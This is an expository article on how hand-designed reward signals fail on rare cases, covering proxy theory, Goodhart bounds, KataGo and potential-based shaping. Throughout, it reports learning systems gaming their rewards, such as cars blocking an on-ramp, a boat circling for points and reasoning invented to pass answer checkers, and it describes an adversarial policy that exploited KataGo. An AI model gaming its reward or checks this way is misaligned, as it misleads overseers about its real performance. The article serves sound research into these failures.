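# How hand-designed training signals fail on rare cases, and whether the failures can be predicted

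## What hand-designed training signals are and where they enter

Training adjusts a machine-learning system to raise or lower a number, and people decide what that number measures. Often what the designers want can't be measured, or measuring it takes too long or is too expensive. Engineers then write a rule that computes a substitute, called a hand-designed training signal, such as points for progress towards a goal, a count of passed tests, or an estimate of how a board game will end. Most of these signals work well on the cases their designers had in mind, but some go badly wrong on a few cases the designers didn't anticipate, and training can steer a system towards those cases.

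Suppose, for example, that a city controls a few automated cars among many human drivers and wants them to keep traffic moving. The city cares about journey times, but average vehicle speed is a convenient stand-in. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that this stand-in is reasonable under typical human driving, because higher speeds then go with better traffic. However, an automated car can raise the average in a way that no commuter would try, by stopping on the on-ramp so that motorway traffic never has to slow down to let it in.

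Blocking the ramp can raise the average speed. In an invented example, nineteen cars are on the motorway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all twenty travel at 25 metres per second for a while, so the average is 25. If it stays put, the other nineteen travel at 30 and it travels at 0, so the average is 28.5. The second outcome scores higher, even though the passengers in the ramp car never arrive. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports simulations in which larger neural networks learned to block the ramp, while smaller ones merged normally.

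### Terms

A policy is the rule by which a system picks its actions: for each state of the world, it assigns a probability to every available action. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, the system receives a number called the reward after each action, and training adjusts the policy to make the long-run total as large as possible. Write *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ for the state and action at time *t*, and γ for a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The return of a policy π under a reward function *R* is then

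J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where E is the average over the states and actions that π produces, and the factor 1 − γ merely puts the total back on the scale of a single reward.

The true objective, *R*, is what the designers want the system to achieve, whether or not anyone can write it down. A proxy, *R̃*, is a measurable signal that training or evaluation uses in its place. Designers train a policy π to raise its score on the proxy, J(π, *R̃*), hoping that its score on the true objective, J(π, *R*), will also rise. Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores well on the proxy and badly on the true objective. It still occurs in newer systems. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems, several of them reward hacks, and argue that large models trained on internet data can make such failures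 worse.

Some proxies are learned, for instance from people's choices between pairs of answers. A hand-designed proxy uses a rule that people wrote, so we can ask what they assumed when they wrote it. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that designers "usually imagine a distribution of behavior" and write a reward that fits it. The design distribution is the spread of cases that the designer had in mind or tested when building the proxy. For the average-speed proxy, this is ordinary human driving.

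A rare configuration is a case whose structure has very low probability under the design distribution, the range of cases the designer imagined. An example is a car parked on a ramp beside a free-flowing motorway. Such a case can still be common in practice, because once a policy has learned to park, the parked car appears on every run.

A design assumption is a condition that must hold for the proxy to agree with the true objective. Using average speed as the proxy assumes that no car will drop out of traffic to let the others go faster. Designers don't think to write this down because human drivers want to get home, so they already meet the condition.

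Pan and colleagues roughly sort design assumptions into three kinds. A proxy may include the right terms but weight them wrongly, as when a traffic reward penalises hard acceleration too lightly. It may substitute one measure of a concept for another, such as speed for commute time. Or it may cover only part of the relevant area, as when a city monitors speeds only on highways, which may push congestion onto local streets.

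### Go, self-play and tree search

Some of the most closely studied failures come from the board game Go, where the true objective, winning, is unusually clear. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19, and whoever holds more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour connected along the grid lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a group that loses its last liberty comes off the board.

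An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. The opponent normally cannot play inside a one-point eye, because the new stone would have no liberties. The exception is a move that captures the group by taking its last liberty. A group with two separate eyes is safe because the opponent cannot fill both in one move. Players call a group alive if its owner can keep it on the board against any attack, and dead otherwise.

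A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players seldom capture dead stones. They stop, agree on which stones are dead, and remove them before counting. Programs usually train under rules without this agreement step, and the board is scored as it stands.

In self-play, a game program learns by playing against itself. AlphaZero, the program in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), learned this way with no knowledge of the game except its rules, whereas the leading chess programs of the time relied on handcrafted expertise. A program like AlphaZero has a neural network whose two main outputs are a policy head, which gives each possible move a probability, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning.

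Before choosing a move, the program runs Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. At each position on the way down, when it is the program's own turn, the search steps to the move *c* with the highest value of

V(c) + k · P(c) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(c)).

Here *V*(*c*) is the average estimate of the positions already explored beyond *c*, *P*(*c*) is the policy head's probability for *c*, *N*(*c*) is the number of earlier visits to *c*, Σ*N* is the total number of visits to all the alternatives, and *k* is a constant. The left-hand term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the right-hand term favours plausible moves that the search has barely tried. After several hundred of these descents, the visit counts become the label for the policy head, and the result of the finished game becomes the label for the value head. The improved network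 then guides the next round of search. As a result, kinds of position that neither side tends to play towards hardly appear in the training data, which matters a good deal for rare cases.

### Four places where a hand-made signal can enter

People can write a rule into the reward, the targets a network learns to predict, its input features, or the way the outcome is scored. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes hand-made parts in all four places in KataGo, a Go program that trains by self-play.

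Take the reward. Most Go programs that learn by self-play pursue only the win. KataGo's search maximises the sum of a result term, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a smaller term for the margin:

u = c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b),

where *x* is the final score difference, *x*₀ the difference that the network expects when the search begins, *b* the width of the board, and *c* a weight that started at 0.5. By this formula, finishing ten points above expectation on a full-sized board is worth about as much as eight extra percentage points of winning chance. Wu added the term on purpose, to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for handicap play, and the arctangent flattens out so that a very large margin brings little extra.

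Training directly optimises errors in the reward. It searches for the policy that earns the highest reward, so if the rule rewards some situation too much, training moves the policy towards that situation.

A network only has to predict a target, or label, and gets no reward for bringing it about. Besides the winner, KataGo's network predicts the final score and who will own each point of the board. These are auxiliary targets, which a network learns to predict because they help it learn the main one. If a label is wrong, the network learns the wrong prediction, and the damage depends on what uses that prediction. The ownership output plays no part in choosing moves, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), so a mistake in it could affect KataGo's play only through the layers that all the outputs share. A mistake in the score prediction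 can affect play more directly, because the margin term in the search relies on that prediction.

Labels can also contain artifacts of the search. KataGo forces some visits to unlikely moves to avoid missing a good one, then applies a fixed rule to subtract most of those visits from the policy label. Without the subtraction, the network would learn to imitate the exploration.

Input features are facts about a position that hand-written code computes and passes to the network alongside the raw board. KataGo's code marks stones with one, two or three liberties, stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder (a chase in which every move threatens immediate capture), and areas that are pass-alive, meaning safe even if their owner never answers another move. Training can correct for errors in these features because the network is scored only on its predictions. If the ladder marker misleads,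 the network can learn to rely on it less and on the raw stones more. But this works only if the raw input contains the missing information and the misleading positions are common enough to affect training. If a feature misleads once in a million games, training does almost nothing to reduce the network's reliance on it.

The last hand-designed part is the rule that scores the outcome, which decides who won or whether an answer counts as correct. Rewards and labels both derive from the result, so they inherit any error in this rule. For example, KataGo's training reads the ownership label off the finished board, so the label can hardly be wrong unless the scoring is. KataGo's self-play used Tromp-Taylor rules, a ruleset for computer Go, with one main hand-made change, which is that a player need not capture enemy stones inside pass-alive territory. This is about as safe as a hand-made change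 to scoring can be, because the rule applies only after an algorithm proves the territory secure.

The rules that grade language models are usually rougher. Many systems now train against a rule-based verifier, a program such as an answer matcher or a set of unit tests that decides whether an output earns reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that checking only the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same score as a sound derivation.

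### Why engineers accept imperfect signals

Engineers generally know that a proxy is imperfect. Pan and colleagues give two reasons for using one anyway: it may be easier to measure than the true reward, or easier to optimise. An example from Dharna and colleagues, a household robot that has to put away a mug, illustrates the second reason. Suppose the robot earns a reward only when the mug is in the sink, and getting there takes ten correct actions in a row, each chosen from four options. Acting at random, it will succeed about once in a million attempts, and until then it has nothing to learn from. A shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate progress such as bringing the mug closer to the sink, gives it feedback from the start.

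Even when training produces a success, a single number at the end does not show which earlier actions deserved the credit. Wu observes that an entire game of Go gives the value head only one noisy win-or-loss result. Labeling the ownership of every point shows the network which region it misjudged, and hand-made aids of this sort sped up KataGo's learning.

### Three explanations of a failure on a rare case

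When a system trained with a hand-designed signal fails on a rare case, the signal is an obvious possible cause but not the only one, and the fix depends on the actual cause.

The proxy may have been wrong on the failing case, as with the blocked on-ramp, where the stationary car did raise the average speed and the rule rewarded it as written. Computing the proxy on the failing case and comparing it with the true objective will show whether this happened. More training on the same signal will not fix this kind of failure and may well make it worse.

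A failure can also occur because the learner saw too few such cases, even though the proxy was right. The natural way to test this is to add the missing cases without changing the signal and see whether the failure goes away. Wu added unusual cases to KataGo's training in advance, so that the network would have some experience of positions that strong play does not produce. Handicap games, most of which gave Black free extra moves, made up 5% of the training games, and another 5% branched into highly unusual openings. But extra cases also give a network the chance to override a misleading input feature, so a recovery is stronger evidence that the reward and labels were sound than that the features were.

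The remaining possibility is that the training signal differed from the rule applied at test time. A system can then play correctly by the rules it learned and lose by the rules the tester uses. Some observers suspected this when a program by Wang and colleagues beat KataGo, which was playing without search. The program won by luring KataGo into passing too early, when a large area KataGo had surrounded still contained a few enemy stones. Human players would have agreed that those stones were dead and removed them, but under Tromp-Taylor scoring KataGo got no points for the territory around them. The suspicion was reasonable because KataGo has optional features for human-style play.

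Wang and colleagues rejected it because they had switched those features off and tested KataGo under the rules it was configured to use, which were at least as common in its training as any other set. This still leaves room for doubt about the other explanations, because KataGo's training mixed many rule variants. Wu estimated that this one made up between a few per cent and 20% of the data, depending on which differences between variants one counts. If the network confused one ruleset with another, the cause would have been too few training cases, even though the tester had applied the right rule.

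## Why accuracy on typical cases does not protect against rare ones

Designers usually check a proxy before training by measuring its average error on a sample of ordinary cases. A low average is reassuring only if the trained system encounters the same mix of cases. Often it doesn't, because training changes what the system does and therefore which states it reaches.

### Errors count where the policy goes

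The occupancy of a policy is how often it visits each state and takes each action there. With later steps discounted as before, it is

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where P is the probability under that policy. These numbers add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over pairs of states and actions. A policy's return is then its average reward under its own occupancy, J(π, *R*) = Σ μ(s, a) *R*(s, a). Subtracting the true return from the proxy return leaves

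J(π, R̃) − J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) · [R̃(s, a) − R(s, a)].

So the proxy overstates a policy's return by the proxy's average error over the cases that policy visits. The formula doesn't include the design distribution. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures misalignment in nearly this way, but takes each error's absolute value so that overestimates and underestimates can't cancel.

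Suppose a proxy is exact in 99.9% of cases under the design distribution and gives a reward that is 1 too high in the other 0.1%. Its mean error is 0.001. If training then produces a policy that spends half its time in those rare cases, the mean error under that policy is 0.5, which is 500 times as large, even though the proxy has not changed.

A spot check could easily miss the over-rewarded cases. Someone who draws 1,000 cases at random from the design distribution has a 37% chance of seeing none of them, and needs about 3,000 draws to reduce that chance to 5%. A learner that starts out behaving in ordinary ways will encounter about 1,000 such cases in a million steps, and will receive too much reward each time.

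The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how bad the error can get. Let *d* be the design distribution, *e* the size of the proxy's error in each case, and *w* = μ/*d* the density ratio, meaning how many times more often the trained policy meets a case than the designer expected. Then

Σ μ · e = Σ d · w · e ≤ √(Σ d · e²) · √(Σ d · w²),

because the average of a product is never more than the product of the two root mean squares. The chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, is χ² = Σ *d* · (*w* − 1)². Since *w* averages 1 under *d*, this equals Σ *d* · *w*² − 1, and so

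mean error under the policy ≤ (root mean square error under the design distribution) · √(1 + χ²).

In the example, the root mean square error is √0.001, or 0.0316. The density ratio is 500 in the overpaid cases and about 0.5 everywhere else, so its mean square is about 250.25 and its root mean square is 15.8. Multiplying 0.0316 by 15.8 gives 0.5, which is the policy's actual error.

The bound is tight here because the policy moved to exactly the cases where the proxy was wrong. If it had moved just as far from the design distribution, but to a different 0.1% of cases where the proxy was right, χ² would be the same and the error would be close to zero. If the policy reaches a case that had zero probability under the design distribution, the density ratio is infinite and the bound gives no protection.

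### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues build this dependence on behaviour into a definition of reward hacking. They start from a base policy π₀, some reference behaviour such as ordinary human driving. A signal counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward over the cases that the base policy visits:

r = E[ (R̃ − J(π₀, R̃)) · (R − J(π₀, R)) ] / (σ̃ · σ) > 0,

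where E averages over the base policy's occupancy, and σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under it. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this happens to a policy with the highest possible proxy return.

The correlation requirement excludes signals that were never reasonable stand-ins for the true reward. For example, training on the negative of the true reward would lower the true reward, but nobody would call that hacking. The comparison with the base policy separates harmful results from merely mediocre ones.

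A proxy can correlate very highly with the true reward and still lead a policy to do badly. To extend the example, suppose that under the base policy, ordinary cases are half successes worth 1 and half failures worth 0, and that the overscored cases are failures that the proxy scores as successes. The correlation is then 0.998. Suppose also that a well-trained policy can succeed in 80% of ordinary cases and can steer into the overscored ones at will. If it sticks to ordinary cases, it averages 0.8 on both measures. If it spends half its time in the overscored cases, its proxy score rises to 0.9 but its true reward falls to 0.4, below the base policy's 0.5. It gets the highest proxy score by spending all its time in the overscored cases, where its true reward is zero.

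Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five simulated settings. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under a sensible base policy, but the correlation broke down when they trained a new policy on the proxy alone. Higher numbers are better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Setting | How the proxy departs from the true reward | True reward, base policy | True reward after training on the proxy |
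|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | Average speed replaces commute time | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic restrictions | Leaves out the political cost of some decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Language model | A small learned reward model replaces a larger one | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Tomato-watering robot | Pays extra for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

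Three of these settings were already known examples of reward hacking, so the table shows that the definition fits familiar failures, but not how often a correlated proxy fails. The definition also depends heavily on the choice of base policy, and any positive correlation is enough, however weak. Still, a designer can check what the definition requires. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound with the same chi-squared term and use that bound to justify a training penalty on unfamiliar occupancy.

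### Why safe proxies hardly exist

One might hope to write a proxy so carefully that raising it could never lower the true reward, whatever the policy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show that this is almost never possible. They use "hackable" in a wider sense than Laidlaw and colleagues, with no base policy. Two reward functions are hackable if there is any pair of policies, π and π′, such that

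J(π, R₁) < J(π′, R₁) and J(π, R₂) > J(π′, R₂).

The proxy and true rewards are unhackable if there is no pair of policies π and π′ for which moving from π to π′ improves the proxy and worsens the true objective.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable. Any difference between two outcomes under this proxy is at least 1, so the missing kitchen can cancel the difference but not reverse it.

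That second proxy is safe only while the robot follows fixed plans. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and does nothing else, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and its value to the owner. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, although it is worth less to the owner.

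Skalse and colleagues prove that the same problem arises in every finite environment. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A proxy that gives every policy the same return is useless for training, so a useful proxy is safe only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

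Return is linear in visit counts, which are occupancies without the factor 1 − γ. If a policy's visit counts are treated as a point in space, each reward function has a direction in which return rises fastest, and only that direction and a scale affect returns. Let **u** and **v** be unit vectors in these directions for the two rewards, with an angle θ between them. If the directions differ, a small step along **u** − **v** raises the first return and lowers the second, both in proportion to 1 − cos θ, so the pair is hackable.

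The argument works only if that step ends at the visit counts of a real policy. This is always possible if the policies under consideration fill a region with volume, because there is then room to move a little in every direction. Skalse and colleagues show that the policies still fill such a region, so the theorem still applies, if we consider only those that score close to the maximum on the proxy or only those that are nearly deterministic.

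A finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment, is different because there are gaps between the policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. Under that condition, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. With only two policies, for example, the condition fails, and any proxy that is not constant either ranks them as the true reward does or reverses them.

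One can find a safe proxy by slowly rotating the true reward's direction towards one that reverses some pair of policies. Just before the first reversal, the two policies tie, which is harmless. But this only proves that some safe proxy exists. The proxy an engineer wrote may still be unsafe, and a learner that randomizes its actions is not confined to the listed policies.

### Why the true reward often rises first

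Reward hacking is harder to catch because the true reward often improves for a while before it falls. This fits Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses the same geometry to explain why the fall is delayed.

The occupancies that policies can achieve form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Training on a proxy typically starts somewhere inside and moves roughly in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the proxy and true returns both rise. Eventually the path reaches a face. No policy can achieve the occupancies beyond it, so the path continues along the face in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. If this new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true return starts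 to fall.

A two-dimensional example shows how a proxy can match the true reward early in training and fail later. Suppose *x* and *y* are measured from the starting policy, the proxy is *x*, the true reward is *x* + 2*y*, and no policy can have *x* + *y* above 1 or *y* below −2. Training first moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and the proxy and the true reward rise together from 0 to 1. At that point *x* + *y* has reached its limit, so *x* can increase further only if *y* falls. Training then continues along this limit to (3, −2), where the proxy is 3 but the true reward is −1, lower than at the start.

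The path changes direction each time it meets a new face of the polytope. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gains less and less per unit of distance, because the path turns further from the proxy's own direction. Harder optimisation therefore brings more risk, and a smaller angle between the two rewards brings less. The end of the path is also relevant to the density ratio, because a linear quantity reaches its maximum at a corner of the polytope, where a policy never takes most of its available actions. Full optimisation can therefore concentrate the occupancy on a few cases that a more varied base policy seldom visits.

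One study measured how often training on a proxy reward eventually lowers the true return. It used small artificial worlds, including grids of up to 14 squares a side and random environments with up to 512 states. Each world had two randomly drawn reward functions. One served as the true reward, and mixing in increasing amounts of the other produced ten proxies. Across 30,400 data points, the true return peaked and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. In the rest, the true return was highest at the end of full training on the proxy.

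That percentage counts every drop, however small, and comes from rewards made by mixing in random numbers, which is not how people write them, so it does not estimate how often engineered rewards fail. A reward written by a person may be nearly perfect on ordinary behaviour and badly wrong on one rare kind of case, and these experiments did not isolate that kind of error. They do show that the rise and fall can happen without an unusual environment or a learned reward model.

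The geometry allows the true reward to peak more than once, since a later face could turn the path back towards higher true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) covers a narrower setting, in which one adjustable number sets how strongly the choice of outputs favours the proxy. It proves that, under general conditions, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout as that number increases or reverses direction exactly once. Finding the point of reversal still requires some measurement of the true reward.

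### Extreme scores and heavy-tailed errors

In the running example, each over-rewarded case scored no higher than a normal success. The total reward grew only because the policy kept returning to those cases. When a reward has no upper limit, a single case can also score extremely high, so it matters what very high scores consist of.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates two effects of choosing cases by their score. In regressional Goodhart, the score is a case's true value plus noise. If value and noise have the same bell-shaped distribution around zero, a case that scores 10 has a true value of 5 on average, but cases with higher scores are still better on average. In extremal Goodhart, the highest scores come from circumstances unlike those in which the score matched the true value, and the old relationship no longer holds there.

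This can happen because the proxy was too simple. Suppose the true value is *x* − 0.01*x*² and the designer, who has only seen *x* between 0 and 5, uses *x* as the proxy. The error is never more than about 5% in that range, but the true value peaks at *x* = 50, falls to zero at 100, and reaches −200 at 200. It can also happen because the relationship between the proxy and the true value changes at some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, and the car parked on the on-ramp is another example.

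*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when an extreme proxy score is no evidence of high true value. It writes the proxy as *U* = *V* + *X*, the true value plus an error, and examines how the average of *V* among cases where *U* exceeds a threshold changes as the threshold rises. The result depends on the tails of the distributions of *V* and *X*. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows, so huge errors are rare but not vanishingly rare.

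When the true value *V* and the error *X* are independent, their tails determine what happens to the average of *V* as selection for a high total gets stronger. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average of *V* falls back to what it was without selection, because a very large total nearly always comes from a very large error. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average of *V* grows without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that the tail of the discrepancy determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

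Kwa and colleagues mainly examine a common safeguard in training language models on learned rewards. To keep outputs similar to the original model's, engineers subtract a penalty for Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the original's. When rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily large proxy reward with almost no penalty.

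Suppose the original model's reward exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³. Changing the policy so that its reward exceeds 10,000 once in a thousand tries raises the average reward by about 15, with a divergence from the original model of only 0.02. If the reward instead exceeds a million once in 100,000 tries, the average still rises by about 15, but the divergence drops to 0.0003. If the probability of exceeding *x* were e⁻ˣ, each of these changes would raise the average reward by about 10 and produce a divergence of about 10.

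Chi-squared divergence detects what KL divergence misses because it averages the density ratio itself rather than its logarithm. Between the same two heavy-tailed policies, it rises from about a million to about a hundred million.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts with two open reward models, then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed. Using the highest-reward sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. They could not search every possible text, so they may have missed a heavier tail.

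The heavy-tailed failure does not apply to many hand-designed signals, since a checker that gives a reward of 0 or 1 has no extreme values. Kwa and colleagues list bounded rewards as a way to prevent this failure. But bounded rewards can still be hacked, as in the running example, where no error is larger than 1.

The assumption that a proxy's error is independent of the true value is more doubtful. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy whose errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, but occur only when the true value is middling. The highest scores then come from middling cases with large positive errors, so selecting harder for a high score keeps choosing middling cases. They suspect that similar dependence explains why true performance fell in other experiments whose reward models seemed light-tailed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops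 the independence assumption and describes a case in which a thinner tail on the error makes the true value fall faster. Hand-written rules are especially likely to break the assumption because they fail on particular kinds of cases rather than at random, so light-tailed errors are not enough to show that a hand-designed proxy is safe.

### From a possible failure to an actual one

Most of these theorems prove that a bad policy exists, but training may never produce it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts any pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, including pairs in which an excellent policy scores badly on the proxy. For example, a dishwashing reward would undervalue a policy that solves climate change, but this hardly matters because a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely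 to find one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related objection that knowing a pair of reward functions is hackable is not enough to predict whether training will produce a good or bad policy.

Kwa and colleagues similarly concede that policies combining huge reward with tiny divergence are one family among many that score well, and that the policy training reaches depends on how the training proceeds. They think it more likely that reward and divergence will both grow, in which case the true value could also grow.

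Whether training finds a flaw depends largely on how hard the flaw is to find by chance. If one ordinary step in a thousand lands in a case where the reward is too high, a learner will find it almost immediately. If reaching that case takes a long run of exactly right actions, as with the household robot and its mug, random exploration will hardly ever succeed. The flaw may then go unnoticed through training, until a stronger learner finds it or a different source of experience exposes it. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, for example, larger networks learned to block the ramp and smaller ones did not.

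The positions that a Go program meets depend on both players, so an opponent can change how often each position comes up even when the program's own policy stays the same. An attacker can train specifically to steer the game away from the positions that self-play visits. Wang and colleagues' program beat KataGo by playing towards positions that KataGo handled badly.

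## Shaped rewards and the loops they pay for

A shaping reward gives a learner feedback long before it first reaches its goal. But if the learner can repeat the same progress, it can keep collecting the reward without ever reaching the goal. Such a loop may be only a few steps long, so the learner will often find it by ordinary trial and error.

### A bicycle and a boat

In an early case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a particular place, as described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their account of the first experiments. They rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it", and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting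 point.

If the goal is far away, each lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius brings the bicycle 40 metres closer and then takes it 40 metres back. The program earned reward on the first half of the lap and lost none on the second. The design assumed that a rider keeps the ground already gained, so it would have suited a person cycling to the shops, who seldom turns round halfway.

Some retellings give a different cause for the circling. In the lecture slides *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), the extra reward is for balancing, and the bicycle may circle because turning towards the goal risks a fall. That could also happen, but the passage Klassen quotes attributes the circling to the one-sided reward for progress.

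OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat trained to play CoastRunners, a racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the route. The game doesn't directly reward progress around the course, but OpenAI included it in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The boat learned to turn in a large circle in an isolated lagoon, knocking over three targets and timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

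OpenAI also remarks that the vast majority of humans would try to complete the course. The score was therefore designed for people who race, and among them a high score probably does go with a good race. The boat had no incentive to race apart from the score, so nothing kept it out of the lagoon. Its training did succeed in raising the score, since circling earned more points than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

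### What a loop is worth

Suppose a goal lies ten steps away along a straight track. Each step towards it earns 1, each step away costs nothing, and arriving earns a further 20 and ends the episode. Let γ be 0.99, and leave out the factor 1 − γ, which rescales every return equally. Walking straight to the goal then earns

(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹) + 20γ⁹ = 9.56 + 18.27 = 27.83.

Stepping forward and back forever earns 1 on every second step:

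1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) = 50.25.

So the learner does better by never arriving. The designer could raise the reward for arrival, but it would have to exceed about 49, because the learner can also walk up to the last square and shuttle back and forth there. With γ = 0.999, which makes distant rewards count for more, the threshold rises to about 499. A reward of 100 for arriving would therefore work under the first value of γ and fail under the second.

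Penalizing each step doesn't necessarily prevent these loops either. In an undiscounted example from Klassen, every step gives a reward of −1, a step in the right direction adds 3, and reaching the goal gives 100. One step forward and one back still gain 1 overall, so an agent that repeats this loop long enough can collect more than 100 without reaching the goal.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

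The obvious repair is to take back the reward when the learner retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to do this in general, and traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that broke their rule. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. On moving from *s* to *s*′, the learner receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

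F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem states that the policies that are best with this addition are exactly those that were best without it. The reason is a cancellation. Over an episode of *T* steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these cancel and only the terms for the starting and final states remain. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the final state's term vanishes as *T* goes to infinity, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. This leaves −Φ(*s*₀), which the policy cannot affect because it does not choose the starting state.

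If the potential on the ten-step track is minus the number of steps left to the goal, the first step forward now earns 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09, and stepping back again earns 0.99 × (−10) + 9 = −0.9. Moving back and forth between those two squares forever earns a discounted total of exactly 10 in shaping reward. Walking to the goal earns the same total, so the two policies differ only in the reward for arriving.

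Shaping of this form shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so it also preserves the ranking of suboptimal policies and meets the strict condition that Skalse and colleagues proved for unhackable rewards.

The potential can still make learning much faster or slower. Klassen notes that the ideal Φ is the best return obtainable from each state. A designer who knew those values would have little need for training, but a rough estimate is enough. In one of Ng and colleagues' test problems, a move on a grid goes as intended with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another, numbered flags must be collected in order, and the potential rises with each flag collected. A bad potential can waste a lot of exploration, as Parr points out, but it doesn't change the best policy.

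Ng and colleagues also call the potential-based form necessary, meaning that any other addition to the reward may produce a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task. Some other additions are harmless in particular tasks, as the reward of 1 per forward step was on the ten-step track once arrival was worth more than about 49. But if a loop earns a surplus, someone can always construct a task in which leaving the loop is worth slightly less than staying in it. A designer who wants a guarantee without studying the task therefore has to use the potential-based form.

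### When the guarantee fails

Real training runs usually cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps, so the last term of the sum, γᵀΦ(*s_T*), doesn't vanish. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the policy affects which state comes last, so the shaped and original rewards can favour different policies.

Suppose the household robot has a time limit. It can put the mug on a nearby shelf, which is worth 2, or carry it towards a sink that is too far away to reach in time, which is worth nothing. The potential is 0 at the start and at the shelf, and 5 close to the sink. Without discounting, the total reward with shaping is 2 for using the shelf and 5 for walking towards the sink, so the robot learns to run out of time near the sink, even though its path contains no loop.

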